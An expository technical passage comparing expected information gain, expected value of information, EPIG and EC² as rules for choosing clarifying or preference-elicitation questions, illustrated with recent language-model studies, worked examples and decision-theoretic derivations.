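Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A correct answer was worth 1 in the animal game and 10 in a medical diagnosis task with 15 possible diseases. The third task was to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of that user's earlier choices. In the fourth, the agent shopped online using instructions with details removed.

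They compared EVOI with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. By their count, EVOI matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold. The table gives Gemini's results on the animal and medical tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its score | EVOI score |
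|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The last row is further evidence that the estimates were too high. If they were accurate, the expected benefit of each question would exceed the penalty for asking it, and the agent would do at least as well on average as one that never asked.

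The margins are also uncertain. At a cost of 0.05, EVOI leads by 1.36 in this table but by only 0.26 in the appendix, for the same model and tasks. The appendix also shows some small losses for EVOI. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, EVOI scored 14.14, while asking a fixed 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40.

None of the baselines chose questions by EIG, so the study mainly tests when to stop asking. A confidence threshold doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. In one pair of examples, the EVOI agent stopped earlier than a 90% threshold would have in the animal example and later in the diagnosis example. The extra questions in the diagnosis example corrected a mistake. An EIG rule that assigned the same value to every bit would have the same weakness as the confidence threshold.

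The flight task offers some evidence that the choice of question also helped. With GPT-4.1, EVOI achieved a reward of 0.36 with an average of 1.5 questions, while the fixed-number method needed four. But part of this difference may have come from stopping early for users whose preferences were already clear.

In the medical task, the model was prompted for five questions that would each roughly halve the set of possible diseases. Such questions score highly on EIG when the diseases are equally likely. EVOI was then used to choose only among those five, so it could not select a question about a rare but serious disease unless the model had proposed one.

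### Measuring disagreement between answers

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use information gain to teach a language model to ask clarifying questions. They measure uncertainty about the assistant's answer and need no utility parameters. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups is zero if all five agree.

The system then proposes three clarifying questions, simulates a user's reply to each, and has the five models answer again. The question that reduces the entropy most becomes a training example. This calculation happens only during training. Afterward, a single model decides whether and what to ask.

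Yang and colleagues tested the effect of information gain by training one model on questions selected using it and another on questions selected without it. They used a separate language model to judge how often each model's questions were about the right missing detail.

| Benchmark | With information gain | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 55.2% | 43.1% |
| IN3 | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| CLAMBER | 62.3% | 45.0% |

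These large differences show that a measure of information can be useful for choosing clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues did not compare this measure with EVOI. They left out earlier methods based on the expected value of perfect information because those methods assume a list of candidate questions already exists.

Their measure is closer to the assistant's behaviour than EIG about utility parameters is. A detail that wouldn't change any model's answer gets no score. But the models can agree on an answer that doesn't suit the user. If all five recommend the same steak restaurant to a vegetarian, the entropy is zero and no question can reduce it. The system partly guards against this by using another model to check whether the request lacks essential information. When trained on entropy alone, it decided correctly whether to ask 74.6% of the time on ClariLM-test, compared with 79.6%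 for the full method.

The score also uses only one simulated reply per question, whereas EIG averages over all possible replies. A question can look better or worse than it is because of the particular reply the model generated.

### Information about the answers to be predicted

Another approach is to measure uncertainty about the answers the system will later need to predict. *Expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) does this. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, use it to choose survey questions for a system that makes a language model answer as a particular person would. They represent the person's values by 32 numbers and proceed as follows:

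1. Choose the target questions, whose answers the system will have to predict.
2. Draw 64 possible sets of values from the current belief.
3. For each set, predict how the person would answer the target questions and each question the system could ask.
4. Work out how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy of the predicted target answers, and average over the possible answers.
5. Ask the question with the largest average reduction, update the belief, and repeat.

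If T is the set of target questions and Y_t is the person's answer to target t, the score is

$$EPIG(q) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left[H(Y_t) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,H(Y_t \mid r)\right]$$

EPIG counts information about the person's values only if it helps predict the targets. In the earlier examples, EPIG avoids one of EIG's mistakes but repeats another. The target for the travel site is the flight the user would choose. The phone's set-up program has two targets, the user's preferred text size and alert setting.

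| Question | EIG (bits) | EPIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred flight time | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| Taste in meals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading glasses | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Shared office | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0 |

The question about taste in meals now scores zero, because the answer doesn't help predict which flight the user would choose. EPIG still ranks the question about the shared office above the one about reading glasses, although only the answer about glasses can change a setting. It also gives a prediction about a ringtone the same weight as one about losing a user's photos, unless the designer weights the targets differently.

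EPIG suits Xu and colleagues' task because the system's job is to predict answers, and each correct prediction counts equally. The knowledge gradient that Pallone and colleagues tested has a similar aim, but it measures the chance of a wrong prediction instead of the entropy.

They tested the method on 848 people from the World Values Survey, with 131 questions to choose from and eight held-out answers to predict for each person. The system stopped when the best remaining question's score fell below a set fraction of the first question's score. After an average of 8.1 questions, it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would bring. Computerised adaptive testing, a standard method for shortening questionnaires, achieved at most 42.2% with its own stopping rule.

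The absolute difference in accuracy was small, at 1.65 percentage points, because even the full set of answers improved the predictions only slightly. On a second survey, about opinions and beliefs, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Adaptive testing asks the question that gives the most information about a person's position on a single scale, so it is related to EIG. But one scale may be too simple for values on topics from religion to immigration. Adaptive testing's poor result could therefore come from its model of the person rather than its rule for choosing questions. Xu and colleagues also ran BED-LLM, which uses EIG, but it represents people with 1,500 written profiles and makes its own predictions, so that comparison doesn't isolate the rule either.

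### Wrong beliefs and invented utilities

The system calculates both value of information and information gain from its own belief, so overconfidence distorts both scores. In the earlier example, the system chooses between option A, which only enthusiasts value, and option B, which is worth 0.6 to everyone, and it can ask a question that reveals the user's type for certain.

| System's belief in "enthusiast" | EIG (bits) | Estimated EVOI | Actual gain from asking |
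|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If asking the question carries a penalty of 0.05, an EVOI system with either wrong belief will not ask it. It loses the most in the second row, because it wrongly recommends A to everyone. An EIG system that always asks a fixed number of questions would still discover the user's type, but one that stops when the expected gain is small could make the same mistake.

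Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, the task with the highest stakes. The soft-attribute study indicates how much such errors can matter. Its recommender became overconfident about the user when it treated its uncertain estimate of what a word like "funny" means as exact. Accounting for that uncertainty improved recommendations by 10–15% on simulated data and by up to 20% on film ratings. These tests used EVOI, but the correction also changes how the system learns from answers, so it should help an EIG system too.

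Errors in the utilities affect EVOI more directly. If B is really worth 1.1, the question in the first row has no value, but the system still estimates its value at 0.20. The error doesn't change the EIG. Even an error of scale can change how many questions the system asks. Dong and colleagues set the reward for a correct diagnosis at 10, so a question that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by two percentage points would be worth 0.20, well above a penalty of 0.05 for asking. With a reward of 1, it would be worth 0.02, and the agent would not ask it. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change which question ranks first, but changing one outcome's value relative to another can.

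A language model may be a poor source of these values. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 models the same pieces of information and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a stated purpose. The correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.2 and 0.6. One piece was an argument that having many political parties makes majorities harder to reach. For a purpose that concerned opposing collectivism, Llama 3.3 70B gave a probability of almost 1 that this argument was worth pursuing, and Qwen 2.5 72B gave almost 0.

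These scores aren't utilities, and De Lima and Yang gave the models no specific decision to make. Models might give more similar estimates of how bad it would be to book the wrong flight. But the results suggest that a designer who uses a language model to estimate the value of information will get different questions from different models.

EIG avoids this problem only while it is choosing questions, and only if the response model doesn't depend on the utilities. In the robot experiments, the predicted answers came from the reward function, so errors in it would change the EIG too. After the questions end, an EIG system still needs utilities to choose an option for the user.

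## Questions that pay only in combination: where one-step value of information fails

EVOI as defined so far is a *one-step rule*, meaning it scores each question as if it were the last one before the system has to choose. When more questions will follow, it can pick a poor question or stop asking too early. These failures are the strongest argument for using entropy instead.

The game of Twenty Questions shows both. Suppose a person thinks of one of 100 equally likely animals and answers yes/no questions truthfully. The system earns 1 for naming the right animal and nothing otherwise, so an immediate guess is worth 0.01. If it first asks a question to which the answer is "yes" for k of the animals, it can then guess among the animals that fit the answer. Its chance of being right is

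$$\frac{k}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{k} + \frac{100-k}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{100-k} = 0.02$$

The k cancels out, so every question that splits the list has an EVOI of 0.01, however uneven the split. "Is it a cat?" has the same EVOI as a question that halves the list, although its EIG is 0.081 bits and the halving question's is 1 bit.

If the system can ask only one question, the tie is correct. With more questions, halving is much better.

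| Questions asked | Chance of being right, halving the list | Chance of being right, naming one animal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 16% | 5% |
| 6 | 64% | 7% |
| 7 | 100% | 8% |

An EVOI system won't necessarily name one animal at a time, but its scores don't favour questions that halve the remaining possibilities. It may also ask no questions at all. If each question subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, no question is worth asking on its own, so the system guesses immediately and expects to earn 0.01. Seven halving questions would subtract at most 0.14 from a guaranteed payoff of 1.

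### Two needs that count only together

The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose a phone company's assistant has to recommend one of two plans. The premium plan covers calls from abroad and a second line for a partner, but its price makes it worth 1 to a user who needs both and 0 to anyone else. The standard plan is worth 0.6 to everyone. Each need has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent.

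The premium plan has an expected utility of 0.25, so the standard plan is the best option. If the user says that they travel abroad, the figure rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. If they say that they don't, it falls to 0. The assistant recommends the standard plan either way, so the EVOI is 0, and the same is true of the question about a second line. But if the assistant asks both questions, it can give the premium plan to the quarter of users who need it:

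$$0.25(1) + 0.75(0.6) - 0.6 = 0.1$$

It doesn't always have to ask both. Half of all users don't travel, and for them it can stop after one question, so it gets the full 0.1 with 1.5 questions on average.

EIG over all the parameters gives each of the two questions 1 bit, so an EIG system would at least ask something. But suppose the assistant could also ask whether the user wants bills on paper or by email, where both answers are equally likely and both plans offer both options. That question also yields 1 bit, so EIG scores it the same as the two questions that are valuable together, even though its answer has no bearing on which plan to choose.

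Information gain about the best plan does distinguish the question about travel from the question about bills. Before any questions, the premium plan has a 25% chance of being the best one, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. If the user travels, the chance rises to 50% and the entropy to 1 bit. If not, the entropy falls to 0. The average entropy after asking about travel is therefore 0.5 bits, so that question yields 0.311 bits about the best plan, while the question about bills yields none.

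This measure can also miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the premium plan's main feature works only between two phones of the same make, and the user and their partner each independently have one of two equally common makes. Asking about either phone alone reveals nothing about whether the two match, so each question yields 0 bits about the best plan and has an EVOI of 0. The two answers together determine which plan is best.

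### Why value can grow as information accumulates

Economists call this pattern a *non-concavity* in the value of information, meaning that over some range, each extra piece of information is worth more than the one before. The classic result is from Radner and Stiglitz (1984). Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that a small amount of information has no marginal value in Radner and Stiglitz's model. Free information never makes a decision worse on average, so unless the information is useless, its value must show increasing returns at some point. The original proof assumes finitely many states and signals, and Chade and Schlee's later paper, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gives conditions for the result in a more general setting.

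In the choice between option A, which only enthusiasts value, and option B, a single "yes" to a question that users answer correctly 55% of the time raises the belief that the user is an enthusiast only from 0.50 to 0.55. Suppose the system can word the question three ways and the user's errors are independent. Two yeses raise the belief to 0.599, just short of the 0.60 needed to switch to option A, and three raise it to 0.65. Asking once or twice is therefore worth nothing, but asking three times is worth about 0.006.

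This affects how a system should divide its questions among several options. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that with many identical alternatives it is often better to ignore some than to spread the measurements evenly. Suppose there are three independent options like A and the system can ask three of these unreliable questions. Asking one question about each option has no value, but asking all three about the same option has a value of 0.006. Maximizing EIG would wrongly spread the questions across the options, because a second question about one option yields slightly less information than a first question about another. Frazier and Powell also show that further measurements have diminishing returns once the system has measured each alternative enough times.

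Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the increasing returns depend on how one measures information and who chooses it. If information is measured by the expected fall in entropy, and the system always gets the most useful information of a given amount, the value never shows increasing returns. The proof relies on mixing. For example, the phone assistant can ask about travel alone, which yields 1 bit and is worth 0, or toss a coin to decide whether to ask both relevant questions or neither, which yields 1 bit on average and is worth 0.05. Whitmeyer also finds that if the system instead gets the least useful information of a given amount, small amounts almost always have no value.

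One-step EVOI still fails despite this result. To toss the coin, the assistant must already know that the pair of questions is valuable, but a one-step rule only evaluates questions individually.

A question can also gain value from information that the system will get anyway. If the phone company's registration form already asks about a second line, the question about travel is worth 0.1 instead of 0. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) develops this idea in a model where the promise of free information makes it worthwhile to buy a little more, and tests the model's predictions in the laboratory.

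### Why information behaves better

Pallone and colleagues' proof relied on the fact that information adds up from one answer to the next. For two answers, this *chain rule* is

$$I(\theta; r_1, r_2) = I(\theta; r_1) + I(\theta; r_2 \mid r_1)$$

Here I is information about the parameters, and the last term is what the second answer adds once the system knows the first. Value adds up in a similar way. In the animal game, seven halving questions raise the expected payoff by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.36, which together make 0.99. What matters is that these gains can grow, while gains in information can't if the errors in different answers are independent given θ. In that case,

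$$I(\theta; r_2 \mid r_1) = H(r_2 \mid r_1) - H(r_2 \mid \theta) \;\le\; H(r_2) - H(r_2 \mid \theta) = I(\theta; r_2)$$

On average, knowing the first answer can make the second easier to predict but never harder, and the randomness in how the person answers stays the same. A question with zero EIG before the first answer will therefore still have zero EIG after it. Choosing questions by EIG may waste some on irrelevant matters, but EIG can't be zero for a question that is half of a valuable pair.

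This property is a form of diminishing returns called *submodularity*, and it makes greedy choices fairly safe. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses it to choose a set of observations that, with high confidence, provides at least about 63% of the information in the best possible set. For questions asked one after another, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) reports a bound for greedy EIG when answers are error-free and the aim is to identify θ exactly: the expected number of questions is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the minimum, where p_min is the probability of the least likely value of θ. For 100 equally likely animals, that multiple is 5.6.

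The guarantee applies only to identifying θ. Suppose the system only has to decide whether to offer a cat poster or a general wildlife poster, and it can ask about only one animal at a time. "Is it a cat?" settles the choice immediately, but all 100 questions have the same EIG. A system that happens to leave cats until last needs about 50 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the same greedy rule can perform very badly when many values of θ lead to the same decision.

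### How often one-step EVOI goes wrong

EVOI has diminishing returns in some problems. Shperberg and Shimony (2017), in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, study a buyer who can have wines tested before choosing one, but must decide in advance which to test. They prove that returns diminish if the wines' qualities are independent and the buyer already knows the quality of the current favourite. The phone plans don't meet a similar condition, because two questions concern the same option.

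If the favourite's quality is uncertain, a greedy buyer may stop too early. Suppose the favourite is equally likely to score 7, 8 or 9 and its only rival 6, 7 or 8. Testing either wine alone can't change the choice. Testing both will show one time in nine that the favourite scores 7 and the rival 8, so the two tests together are worth 1/9. Dependence between wines can also make the rule fail. In another of their examples, each of two tests is worth 1.5 alone but the pair is worth 4.75, because the two results together reveal the quality of a third, untested wine.

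Such cases did little harm in Shperberg and Shimony's experiments, which used ratings of white wines and random testing costs to compare greedy selection with an exhaustive search over batches. Greedy selection achieved 99% of the best possible value after costs on average, and 98% with about 20 wines. Running it twice, once with the favourite's test included from the start, raised the 98% to 99%. But each wine had a wide spread of possible qualities, so a single test could often change the choice. Preference questions that each cover a small part of a user's needs are more likely to be worthless alone, as they were in the later stages of the car-rental study.

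Two papers give results for related problems. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) bounds the performance of a one-step value rule when returns diminish, and shows that returns do diminish when there are two alternatives. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) notes that plausible general claims about the value of information are false, so any guarantee has to restrict the decision problem.

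### Planning the whole sequence

The direct remedy is to value a question by everything it makes possible later. Boutilier does this by treating elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the system can't see the true state. Here the state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which has a cost and updates the belief, or recommend an option, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount on future rewards that Boutilier includes, the value of a belief is

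$$V(P) = \max\left\{EU^*(P),\; \max_q\left[\sum_r P(r \mid q)\,V(P_r) - c(q)\right]\right\}$$

where c(q) is the cost of the question. One-step EVOI replaces the V on the right with EU*, as if the system had to choose straight after the answer.

The phone assistant works backwards from the second question, subtracting 0.02 from utility for each question asked. If it learns that the user travels, asking about a second line gives an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78. If the user doesn't travel, the standard plan gives 0.6. Asking about travel is therefore worthwhile, because its expected utility is 0.5(0.78) + 0.5(0.6) − 0.02 = 0.67, which is more than 0.6.

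Boutilier gives a larger example with seven outcomes. Six form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, but the system doesn't know which two. The liked outcomes are worth about 0.95 and the other four in the ring about 0.05. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe decision leads to the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

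| What the system knows | Best risky decision | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| One outcome the user likes | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Both outcomes the user likes | 0.95 | 0.75 |

No single answer can change the choice, so a system using one-step EVOI asks nothing and picks the safe decision. If answers are error-free, a system that plans ahead can find the liked pair with 2.67 questions on average. After subtracting 0.02 per question, the gain is about 0.15. A system using EIG wouldn't reliably choose these questions. Asking whether the safe outcome is worth more than 0.75 yields 1 bit but doesn't affect the choice, while asking whether the user likes a particular outcome in the ring yields only 0.918 bits.

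Planning takes a lot of computation. Boutilier approximated V in advance, which took more than three hours on a computer of the time for a problem with only four outcomes. The system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, but errors in the approximation often made it repeat questions or ask nonsensical ones. Faster computers help only to a limited extent. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) points out that the general problem is NP^PP-complete, which is widely believed to be harder than NP-complete, and that the number of states in the POMDP grows exponentially with the number of questions.

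### Greedy rules that keep the decision in view

Golovin and colleagues looked for a score that takes account of the final decision and still has diminishing returns. Their method, *equivalence class edge cutting* (EC²), works as follows:

1. List the possible types of user, with their probabilities.
2. Group the types that share a best option.
3. Draw a link between every two types in different groups. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
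4. After each answer, remove every link with at least one end that the answer rules out.
5. Ask the question expected to remove the most weight, and stop when no links remain.

Once no links are left, every remaining type has the same best option, even if the system still doesn't know the user's type. In the example with the two posters, each link connects cat to one of the 99 other animals. "Is it a cat?" removes all 99 links whatever the answer, while "Is it a dog?" removes about two on average.

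For the phone plans, the scores compare as follows.

| Question | EVOI | EIG (bits) | Information about the best plan (bits) | Link weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two needs: do you travel abroad? | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 83% |
| Two needs: paper bills or email? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Matching phones: which make is yours? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Matching phones: paper bills or email? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

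The question about bills removes so many links because it rules out half of the types in every group, and a link remains only if the types at both ends remain. EC² therefore scores the relevant question only slightly higher in the two-needs case, and no higher in the matching-phones case. Even with EC², it still matters to leave irrelevant parameters out of the model.

Even so, this way of counting avoids a much worse failure. Imagine that exactly one of 1,024 options suits a user. Ten rating questions each reveal one binary digit of that option's number, but half of all users read the scale backwards, which flips every digit. An eleventh question reveals which way a user reads it. On its own, each of these 11 questions yields no information about the best option, so its EVOI is also 0. Only questions like "Is it option 37?" have a positive score, and a system that asks those needs about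 512 on average. EIG over the option and the reading direction together gives each of the 11 questions 1 bit, so a system that uses it finishes in 11 questions. A system that uses EC² does too.

Golovin and colleagues use this construction to prove that one-step EVOI and greedy information about the best option can both cost about n/log n times the minimum, where n is the number of types. The same holds for any greedy rule that looks only at the updated probabilities of the groups. EC² also depends on the types within each group, and its expected cost is at most

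$$2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$$

times the minimum. For 100 equally likely types that is 10.2. This is a worst-case limit, and in the example with the scale EC² needs no extra questions at all.

The guarantee assumes that the system starts with the correct probabilities, that each type belongs to exactly one group, and that a user's type determines every answer. To allow for mistakes, Golovin and colleagues treat each possible pattern of answers as a separate type. The aim is to reach the decision the system would have made after asking every question. But some patterns are extremely unlikely, which weakens the guarantee. If each of 20 answers has a 3% chance of being wrong, the pattern with all 20 wrong pushes the multiple above 140. A different starting distribution improves the guarantee when all questions cost the same. If errors can make two users with different needs give identical answers,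 no rule can always tell them apart. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that, in this case, the original links between causes can remain even after every test.

A faster version of EC² scores questions using only the groups' updated probabilities, so it also fails on the example with the scale. Golovin and colleagues tested this version on choices between lotteries, using the answers to work out which of four economic theories best described a simulated person. With noisy answers and the theories' parameters fixed, it identified the theory more accurately than information gain did, and one-step EVOI did worse than random questions. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the fast version.

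### When several options would do

Users are often happy with more than one option. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to overlapping groups by linking sets of k types that no single option suits. Linking pairs isn't enough, because every two of three types can share a suitable option even when no option suits all three. The guarantee becomes k ln(1/p_min) + 1, where k is at most one more than the largest number of options that suit any one type. It still assumes error-free answers, and the computation grows exponentially with k.

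Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each option its own set of links, which separates the types it suits from those it doesn't. The system can stop as soon as one set is empty. If f_i is the fraction of option i's link weight that the answers have removed, the overall score is

$$f = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

This reaches 1 when any f_i does, and Chen and colleagues prove that it keeps the diminishing returns that a greedy rule needs. With m options, the guaranteed multiple is 2m ln(1/p_min) + 1. Options that never suit the same type can share a set of links, which replaces m with the number of sets. For 12 options and 100 equally likely types, the multiple is 112 if each option has its own set and 29 if three sets are enough.

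The method also lets the designer set a tolerance, so that an option counts as suitable if it is nearly as good as the best one. The system then no longer asks questions just to tell apart users who would lose almost nothing from the same recommendation. This partly accounts for the size of losses, which grouping users by best option ignores, but all losses above the tolerance still count the same.

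Chen and colleagues tested the new method on film preferences, asking simulated users to choose between two films until the system found a suitable group of similar films. It needed fewer questions than one-step EVOI and every other method except that of Javdani and colleagues. That method failed to choose a single question within an hour when each film belonged to five groups. On a task in which a robot locates a button by touch, one-step EVOI did about as well as the new method. Chen and colleagues think this is because the robot needed only a few tests.

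All these methods minimise the cost of reaching a good enough decision, but they don't check whether the decision is worth that cost. If each question costs 0.08, finding the right phone plan costs 0.12 on average and gains only 0.1. An EC² system would still ask, while a planner that solved the full problem would recommend the standard plan without asking any questions.

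## One definition of uncertainty that contains both rules

EIG and EVOI both rank questions by the difference between a measure of the current belief and the average of that measure after the answer. They use different measures, but a definition from decision theory covers both.

Lindley measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962), Morris DeGroot replaced entropy with a general measure of uncertainty. According to Bect and Zhu's *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (2026), he required that the measure never be negative, that it be zero when the system is certain, and that no question raise it on average. Shannon entropy meets these conditions when θ has finitely many possible values, and so do many other measures.

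Philip Dawid developed measures of this kind from decision problems in a 1998 paper, *Coherent Measures of Discrepancy, Uncertainty and Dependence*. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, then gave a general treatment. Suppose that a system must take some action a, and that L(θ, a) is the loss if the true parameters are θ. *Decision-theoretic entropy* is the smallest expected loss that the system can achieve under its current belief:

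$$H_L(P) = \min_a \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,L(\theta, a)$$

Suppose option A is worth 1 to enthusiasts and 0 to others, option B is worth 0.6 to everyone, and the loss is regret. Recommending B to an enthusiast then has a loss of 0.4, and recommending A to anyone else has a loss of 0.6. If p is the probability we assign to the user being an enthusiast, the entropy is the smaller of 0.4p and 0.6(1 − p).

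| Belief in "enthusiast" | Best option | Decision-theoretic entropy | Shannon entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 0.04 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.6 | A or B | 0.24 | 0.971 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.12 | 0.722 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |

Shannon entropy peaks at 0.5, where the two types are equally likely, while decision-theoretic entropy peaks at the switch point, 0.6, because the system's expected loss is highest there even with its best choice.

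Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under broad conditions, the peak entropy also equals the smallest worst-case loss a system can achieve without knowing the right belief. In the example, a system that recommends A with a probability of 40% has an expected regret of 0.24 with either type of user, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. This connects the definition to the minimax-regret methods for car rental and utility thresholds, although those methods recommend a single option instead of randomising.

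### Value of information as a fall in entropy

To derive EVOI, let the actions be the options and let the loss be minus the utility. The smallest expected loss is then minus the highest expected utility, so H_L(P) = −EU*(P). The average fall in this entropy is

$$H_L(P) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,H_L(P_r) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,EU^*(P_r) - EU^*(P) = EVOI(q; P)$$

Using regret as the loss gives the same result, because regret only adds the utility of the person's truly best option, and no question changes the average of that utility.

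When the loss is regret, the entropy is also the most that further questions could gain, however many the system asks. At a belief of 0.5 this limit is 0.2, which a single perfectly accurate question achieves. If one question costs more than the limit, the system should stop asking. This check needs no response model or planning ahead, so it avoids the main weakness of one-step EVOI. But it can only justify stopping, because a high limit doesn't show that a worthwhile question exists.

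### The log score

To derive EIG, change the task. The system no longer chooses an option for the person. It has to state a probability for each possible value of θ, and it pays a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the truth. If its forecast is Q, the *log score* is

$$L(\theta, Q) = -\log_2 Q(\theta)$$

A forecast that gave the truth a probability of 1 gets a penalty of 0 bits, one that gave it 1/2 gets 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/1,000 gets about 10 bits. The penalty has no upper limit.

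Suppose the system believes there is an 80% chance that a traveller prefers the morning. The table shows its expected loss for different forecasts.

| Forecast for "morning" | Penalty if morning | Penalty if evening | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.759 |
| 0.80 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.722 |
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.786 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 1.340 |

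The best forecast is the belief itself. To see why this is always so, compare the expected penalty for reporting P with the expected penalty for reporting some other forecast Q. The saving from switching to Q is the left-hand side below. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1,

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\log_2\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\left(\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0$$

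The final step uses the fact that the probabilities in each forecast add up to 1. The saving is zero only if Q and P are identical. The smallest expected penalty is therefore the one for reporting P:

$$H_L(P) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

This is Shannon entropy, and its average fall is EIG.

Statisticians call a score *proper* if an honest forecast has the best expected score. Many scores are proper, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome and has entropy 1 − Σ P(θ)². The log score is both proper and *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the truth. As *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts, José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under mild smoothness conditions, any score with both properties must be logarithmic. His proof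 gave EIG a place in decision theory 23 years after Lindley proposed it.

Locality is a questionable property for a system that learns preferences, because a forecast gets no credit for putting probability close to the true value. Suppose the coffee robot's user would accept 4.5 extra metres to avoid a second near people. A forecast that puts 10% on 4.5 and 90% on 4.6 gets the same log score as one that puts 10% on 4.5 and 90% on 0.5. But a robot that acted on the second forecast would take the wrong path.

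Grünwald and Dawid also describe the log score as a storage problem. To record what people want in as few binary digits as possible, a system should give short codes to likely preferences and long codes to unlikely ones. Apart from rounding, the log score is the length of the code for the person's true preference. EIG is the number of digits a question is expected to save.

### Why information gain favours identification

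EIG is therefore the value of information when the task is to report the parameters. Lindley designed it for this kind of task. A recommender that ranks questions by EIG is choosing them for reporting parameters, even though its task is to make recommendations.

Two features of the reporting job explain the mistakes in the earlier examples. The report covers every parameter in the model, so uncertainty about any of them makes the report worse. Each belief also has its own best report, so any answer that changes the belief also changes the action. A site with two flights has only two actions, and most changes in belief don't change which one is best.

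The flight example shows how much the choice of question depends on the job. Two preferred times and four tastes in meals make eight possible user profiles. The columns for the two questions show how much each lowers the entropy.

| The site's job | Entropy before | Time question | Meals question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight (regret) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Forecast the preferred time (log score) | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
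| Forecast the whole profile (log score) | 2.722 | 0.722 | 2 |
| Forecast the whole profile (Brier score) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Name the whole profile, with a loss of 1 if wrong | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The last three rows all favour the meals question, though they use different scores. Replacing Shannon entropy with another measure of spread would therefore not help the site, and the Brier score makes the imbalance worse. The best question depends on what the site has to identify. If it only has to forecast the time, it chooses the right question even with the log score.

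### Uncertainty about which option is best

Between reporting all the parameters and choosing an option lies a third job, which is to forecast which option is truly best for the person. If X* is that option and the penalty is the log score, a question's value is

$$H(X^*) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,H(X^* \mid r)$$

This rule has a long history in *Bayesian optimisation*, the search for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a robot's controller. Each test measures one setting, and a probability model predicts the rest. *Joint Entropy Search for Maximally-Informed Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi, 2022) describes two methods, entropy search and predictive entropy search, that choose the test expected to reveal the most about which setting is best.

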